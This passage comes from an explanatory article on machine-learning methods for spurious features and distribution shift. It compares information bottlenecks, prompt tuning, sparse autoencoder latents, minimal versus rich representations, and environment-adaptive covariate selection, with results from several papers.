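Their second method, the entropy bottleneck, does not require population labels. It penalises all information in the output and rewards only what helps match an image to its caption. The team trained it on 400 million captioned images and then trained a linear head on ImageNet. On seven shifted datasets, the head's accuracy averaged 51.3%, compared with 50.0% after the same training without the bottleneck. But unchanged CLIP averaged 52.6%, so the extra training lowered accuracy by more than the bottleneck recovered. The team suggests the captioned images may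 have been of lower quality than CLIP's training data.

### Prompts that steer a frozen encoder

Another way to change the features is to add trainable vectors, called prompts, to the inputs of a frozen encoder's layers. The weights stay the same, but each layer now processes the image together with its prompts. In July 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, combined this with an objective modelled on the information bottleneck. Their method, Prompted Information Bottlenecks (PIB), needs only the task's own labels. It adds three terms to the usual loss:

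- **Compression** penalises correlations between the features within a layer.
- **Class separation** penalises variation within classes relative to the distance between classes.
- **Path** penalises layers where the balance of the first two terms is worse than in the layer before.

An optional fourth part learns how to weight compression against class separation in each layer.

PIB averaged 77.3% accuracy on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image tasks. Ordinary prompts averaged 69.4%, and the best earlier prompt method in the comparison averaged 76.4%. The improvement over ordinary prompts is smaller in the ablation, which adds one part at a time. The table shows accuracy on the three groups of tasks in VTAB-1k.

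| Training | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 81.6% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| + compression | 82.0% | 84.9% | 61.2% |
| + class separation | 82.4% | 85.2% | 60.8% |
| + both | 82.8% | 85.5% | 62.3% |
| + both and path | 83.0% | 85.8% | 63.1% |
| Full method | 83.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

On the structured tasks, the gain over ordinary prompts is 3.8 points in the ablation but 8.2 points in the main comparison, where ordinary prompts scored only 55.0%. The ablation is probably the better measure of what the added terms contribute.

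Li and colleagues also tested whether PIB reduces reliance on backgrounds. When the images showed only the background, accuracy was 63.4% with PIB and 67.8% with ordinary prompts. When they showed only the foreground, PIB scored 75.6% and ordinary prompts 73.1%. Under a change of population, PIB scored 73.2% and ordinary prompts 69.8%. All three differences are in the hoped-for direction, but a model that scores 63.4% from backgrounds alone still relies heavily on them.

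The compression term also penalizes correlation between features rather than redundant information. If c and b are independent, it gives no penalty to the features (c, b), although b is redundant, but it gives a large penalty to (c, c, c), which is minimal. The class-separation term discourages features that vary within a class, such as the ground when some cows stand on sand. But if every cow stands on grass, the ground separates the classes as well as shape does, so this term does not suppress it.

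### Picking a few interpretable features

A sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons without labels. This network learns to write each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction is called a latent, and many latents have a meaning that people can describe, such as "mentions of living rooms". If the core and spurious features had separate latents, a head could use the core latents and ignore the spurious ones.

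Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with Gemma 2, a language model from 2024. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they kept the latents whose averages differed most between the two labels, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear head on them. They compared this head with several methods that use the model's full feature vector, including a dense linear head.

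The sparse heads did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no overall advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, the difficult conditions in which the team had expected them to be most useful.

To study covariate shift, the team trained heads on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts. Three test sets were in another language, three used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two contained especially hard cases of grammar and logic. The dense linear heads again generally did better.

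One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The head had selected a relevant feature that was sufficient only in the training population.

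Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much of the harm came from irrelevant latents. They had another language model, o1, rank eight latents for each of three tasks by relevance, based on written descriptions of the latents. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but the third task needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so they conclude that spurious latents were not the main problem.

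*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results on detecting whether a question is answerable. On the training dataset, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and dense linear heads about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely, and some latents matched or beat the dense head. Combining several latents raised accuracy on the training dataset but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Some latents worked well on those datasets, but a search on the training dataset did not find them.

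In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear heads at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests provide little evidence about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a head with few latents generalise better. He thinks a fairer test is to let a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the head may use. Marks and his colleagues had done this with the biographies, removing gender without any examples labelled for it. But deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the autoencoders had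 failed to find the right concepts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) supports that suspicion. On artificial data with known features, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. If dictionaries trained on real encoders are similarly incomplete, they may not have a separate latent for the core feature.

The autoencoders did help reveal a spurious feature. In a dataset of human- and machine-written texts, one latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then noticed that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this from a dense head, which also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on ordinary text.

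### Someone has to know what is unstable

If the user supplied labels for the animal's shape, LEACE would erase the shape just as it erases the ground. The choice of what to erase has to come from outside the algorithm. The linear autoencoder uses background labels, the domain bottleneck uses population labels, and selecting latents by their descriptions relies on a reader's judgement. Reweighting methods such as DERM need similar knowledge, although they leave the features unchanged.

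PIB and the automatic selection of latents use only the task labels, so they can't distinguish a stable clue from an unstable one that predicts the training labels equally well. If each class came from a different camera and nobody noticed, LEACE could not target the cameras' traces because it would have no camera labels. Both other methods would tend to keep those traces.

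## Is a minimal representation safer than a richer one?

A user who doesn't know which features are unstable can still choose how much information the representation keeps. A minimal representation drops everything that isn't needed to predict the training labels, including misleading clues that nobody has noticed. A richer one keeps features that look useless in training but may be needed on a new population.

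### Does compression improve predictions on new populations?

*Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, from September 2025, tests a method meant to make contrastive features minimal. The method splits the encoder's output into a content part and a style part. One extra loss term makes the content parts of an image's two views similar to each other and different from the style part. Another trains a decoder to rebuild each view from its own style part and the other view's content part, so that the style part captures what the views do not share.

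The main experiments used PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images showing seven kinds of object as photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches. The team started with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further, without labels, on three of these styles. They then trained a linear head on 1% or 5% of the labels from the same three styles and tested it on the fourth. With 10% of the labels, they fine-tuned the whole network instead. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four choices of test style.

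| Pretraining objective | 1% of labels | 5% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 42.5% | 56.2% | 64.8% |
| + separation of content and style | 42.9% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| + reconstruction | 44.8% | 57.7% | 67.4% |
| + both | 45.3% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

The two terms together raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points, but compression may not be the reason. The team did not measure how much information the content part lost, and the reconstruction term, which rewards keeping information somewhere in the two parts, produced most of the gain at 1% and 10% on its own. The heads were also trained on fewer than 500 labelled images, and with so few labels, surplus features can lower accuracy even when the population stays the same.

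The paper's theory does not settle whether a minimal representation is safer either. The paper proves an upper limit on the error of the best possible head, and this limit falls as the irrelevant information in the features falls. But with seven equally common classes, the limit is never below 6/7, the error rate of guessing. Within a single population, extra features can't increase the best possible head's error.

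Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, varied the amount of compression directly. Their network predicted the next step of a series with ten numbers per step. They generated each series from a system with only three variables by rotating it at random into ten dimensions and adding some noise. They trained the network on three systems and tested it on three others. The network had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, a trainable bottleneck layer and a linear output.

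Without the bottleneck, the network fitted the training series but failed on new rotations of the same systems and on new systems. With it, the network predicted both about equally well. But the bottleneck worked best at a width of ten, the same as the input, rather than three, the size of the underlying system. Narrower layers did worse, although the activity in the best layer varied mainly along three directions. Removing the bottleneck also removes the only layer that gradient descent trains, so the comparison changes more than the amount of compression. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could make such predictions without a compressed representation.

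Barsbey and colleagues found that training with a large learning rate, which makes gradient descent take larger steps, makes networks both more robust and more compressible. They measured compressibility by deleting between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons and checking how much accuracy remained. In one dataset of coloured digits, 2.5% of the training images had a misleading colour. Larger learning rates made the networks more compressible and more accurate on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. A larger network trained on CelebA showed the same pattern.

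They attribute the robustness to the effect of large steps on the training loss, rather than to compression. Large steps make a network's scores grow quickly, so a network that relies on the spurious feature soon becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. With two classes and 2.5% exceptions, the exceptions contribute 10% of the total log loss if all the scores are 1 or −1. If the scores are 5 or −5, they contribute 95%, and training concentrates on them as if someone had given them more weight. In the experiments, accuracy on the balanced test images was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training.

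Compressibility in this sense also differs from minimality, since three copies of the core feature c are already minimal but still compressible.

### The case for keeping features that look useless

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that training on one population discards features that a later one may need. They compare representations by the lowest loss a linear head can achieve with them. One representation adds nothing to another if concatenating them does not lower that loss. They prove that if two representations are both optimal for the training population, neither adds anything to the other there. In the photographs of cows and camels, the ground b and the shape c are two such representations when b always equals c. But in a new population where both animals appear on both grounds, adding c to b makes perfect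 predictions possible.

Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze it and trained a linear head for CIFAR-100, a set of similar images in 100 classes. Weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 instead, the penalty lowered accuracy by only three points, from 78.9% to 75.9%. The results fit the idea that a penalty removes features the training task doesn't need, though Zhang and Bottou did not identify which features disappeared.

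In their main experiment, they trained up to ten copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which set things like the starting weights and the order of the images. They then froze the copies, concatenated their features and trained linear heads on other datasets.

| Frozen encoder | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
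| One much wider network | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

Joining ten copies of ResNet-50 improved accuracy by 3 points on ImageNet and 12 on iNaturalist. Size alone can't explain this, because the wide network has more weights than the ten copies but was barely more accurate than a single ResNet-50 on iNaturalist. The number of features can't explain it either, because four copies trained separately beat four trained together, where one copy accounted for nearly all of the performance.

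A network also seems to learn useful features and then lose them within a single training run. In a test with few labelled examples, Zhang and Bottou joined the features of five snapshots from one run with a high learning rate. The joined features performed about as well as those joined from five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single snapshot.

In most of these tests, the head trains on labels from the new task, so it can learn which features matter there. A user who has labels only from the old population lacks that advantage. One experiment on the Camelyon slides comes closer to this case, with three hospitals for training and another for testing. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 66.6% at the new hospital when it started from one network, and 76.5% when it started from 20 joined networks. The standard deviation between repetitions also fell from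 9.8 points to 0.5, so part of the benefit may come from averaging out the networks' individual errors.

*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) argues that pretraining on a broader mixture of data does not guarantee that an encoder learns the features a user needs, even if the mixture includes the user's own population. Its counterexample has two features, u and v, and four possible inputs (u, v). The label is positive for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative for (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each of four populations lacks a different input, so a linear head can classify the other three with one feature, which must be u for two of the populations and v for the other two.

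Pretraining mixes all four populations. No linear head can classify all four inputs correctly, so the best one misclassifies the rarest and needs only one feature to classify the rest. If the encoder keeps only that feature, say u, a linear head will later fail on the two populations that require v, even though the pretraining data included both.

Measured in bits, this encoder keeps all the information about the label. The feature u is 0 for every negative input and 1 or −1 for every positive one, so it is sufficient in all four populations, and a head that could square u would make no errors. But the encoder loses information that a linear head can use. The example also assumes that training keeps as few features as possible, which is only partly true of real networks.

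Yang and colleagues cite evidence from real networks, an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues that used pictures joining a handwritten digit to a second image. The second image determined the label, but the digit was 99% correlated with the label in training. A new linear head trained on the biased encoders with balanced data scored 94% when the second image showed clothing and 81% when it came from CIFAR-10. Networks trained on balanced data from the start scored 97% and 90%. The biased encoders had kept most, but not all, of the information a linear head needed.

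### What a minimal representation can lose

An information bottleneck favours features that carry much information about the training label in few bits, and these may be the unstable ones. Federici and colleagues illustrate this with two features, which can again be the animal and the ground. Suppose the photographs are blurred, so the animal's outline matches the label only 80% of the time in every population. The ground matches the label 95% of the time in training and 5% of the time in the new population. Errors in the two features are independent.

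In training, the outline carries 0.28 bits about the label and the ground carries 0.71, so an encoder with room for only one will keep the ground. If the two populations are mixed equally, the latent concept shift is 0.49 bits with both features, zero with only the outline, and 0.71 bits with only the ground. Discarding one feature can therefore remove the shift or increase it, and nothing in the bottleneck objective favours the right choice.

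Compression can also remove the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an encoder is trained to classify land use using only satellite images. Since every training image is a satellite image, encoding that fact doesn't help predict the label, and a minimal representation omits it. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves this for cases where the features that mark the domain are independent of those that determine the class. A classifier using such a representation might confidently label a handwritten digit as a type of land use.

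The paper's experiments, from December 2025, covered 11 datasets, each from one narrow domain such as tissue slides, satellite images or playing cards. The detectors in the table flag an image as unfamiliar if its features lie far from those of the training images. Each figure is the share of familiar images that a detector flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better. The unfamiliar images came either from other datasets or from classes that the team left out of training. The averages omit one dataset with extreme outliers.

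| Features the detector uses | False alarms, images from other datasets | False alarms, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the narrow domain | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both, in two stages | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made DINOv2 much worse at recognising images from outside the domain but better at recognising new classes within it. The detector in the last row first checks an image's frozen features, using a threshold that 99% of the training images pass. If the image passes, the detector uses the fine-tuned features to make the final decision. This combination kept most of the advantage of each set of features.

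These results do not prove that fine-tuning removed all information about the domain. The paper acknowledges that some information may remain that the detectors fail to use.

A minimal representation can also fail when the population stays the same but the user wants a different kind of prediction. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) considers an encoder that is minimal for classification and later has to supply probabilities. Such an encoder merges inputs with the same most probable label, even if that label has a probability of 0.51 for one input and 0.99 for another. No head can then assign those inputs different probabilities.

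In a simulation with ten kinds of input, the label probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The full input and a representation minimal for classification both allowed 75% accuracy, but the log loss was 0.504 nats with the full input and 0.562 with the minimal representation. The difference matched the predicted I(X;Y|Z) almost exactly. In a second simulation, a network learned to compress its input to one number for classification. The increase in log loss was smaller, from 0.499 with the full input to 0.516 with the compressed input, and fine-tuning the network removed nearly all of it.

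A test on real photographs is harder to interpret. Sevetlidis trained some encoders on the label that most human annotators chose and others on the full spread of the annotators' answers. The encoders trained on the majority label were worse at predicting the spread (0.936 nats compared with 0.769), but they were also less accurate at predicting the majority label itself (70.1% compared with 76.5%). The problem arises only if an encoder discards these distinctions, and standard classifiers train with log loss, which rewards keeping them.

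### When is an unstable feature worth using?

A user who keeps only core features also gives up clues that are unreliable in some places and useful in others. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, studied how to decide when to use such clues. In their main example, the outcome is

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise.

The user can observe the cause C₂ but not the cause C₁. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, gives some indication of C₁. The causes and the noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1.

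With C₂ alone, the best prediction has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X lowers it to 1.5. The table shows how these two prediction rules perform if conditions change after training.

| Change since training | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |

When X becomes noisier, its variance rises from 3 to 7, which the user can see without labels. Zuo and Wang's method relies on such signs. It fits a predictor for each subset of the variables and measures each predictor's error in many labelled training environments. It then learns to use summaries of the unlabelled data, such as variances and correlations, to choose a subset for a new environment.

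The last two rows of the table show the limit of this approach. Added noise changes the distribution of C₂ and X in the same way whether it enters through X or through C₁, but the user should drop X in one case and keep it in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled data can choose correctly in both cases.

On real data, the gains were modest. In predicting hourly bike rentals from four weather variables, with each day as an environment, the method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for variables whose relation to the outcome is the same every day, kept none of the four and had an error of 47.4. The lowest error, 30.4, came from a regression that could adjust every coefficient to the day's weather summary. In predicting incomes in different US states, the method's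 error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary regression.

These experiments used weather and census data, not an encoder's features, but they suggest that discarding every unstable variable can worsen predictions more than using some of them badly.

### A rich encoder with a selective head

The two positions are compatible if the encoder keeps as much information as possible and the head uses only the stable features. Kirichenko and colleagues did something like this by training new heads on balanced data, which removed most of the worst-group error on Waterbirds. The two-stage detector is similar in that it uses the rich features to recognise foreign images and narrower ones for the task itself.

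To classify animals correctly on unfamiliar ground, the encoder must represent shape and the head must rely on it. Suppose ten networks train on photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. Nine networks represent only the ground and one represents only the shape, so each representation is minimal on the training data. Each feature is +1 for grass or a cow's shape and −1 for sand or a camel's shape. A user combines all ten features and trains a minimum-norm head on the same photographs, which gives each feature a weight of 1/10. A cow on sand then scores 1/10 − 9/10 = −0.8, so the head classifies it as a camel, even though the features include its shape, which is enough to identify it.

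If the user also has some photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, a head trained on balanced data can put all its weight on the tenth network. No head could do this if the encoder were any one of the other nine. So the rich representation makes the right answer available, but the head needs other data or knowledge to find it.

In the Camelyon experiment, joining the networks helped even though training used no labels from the new hospital. However, the training data came from three hospitals, and the differences between them may have already kept the head from relying on features specific to any one hospital. Bonsai, which reweights the training data so that successive networks learn different features, did better than joining networks trained with different random seeds. It reached 78.2% with only two rounds, compared with 76.5% for the 20 joined networks.

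Fine-tuning the encoder to select features can undo the benefit of a rich representation. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned their joined networks together on a new task, the results were very poor. They got far better results by fine-tuning each network separately, freezing them all, and then training one head on the joined features. They suspect that a single training run reduces a rich representation to the few features needed for the task, as in pretraining.

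Rich features also have practical drawbacks. With 20 encoders, all of them must run on every image. Zhang and Bottou trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of all 20, and it reached 73.2% at the new hospital, keeping about two thirds of the improvement. A head trained on rich features also needs more labelled data, so a user who knows which features are misleading and has only a few dozen labels is probably safer dropping those features.
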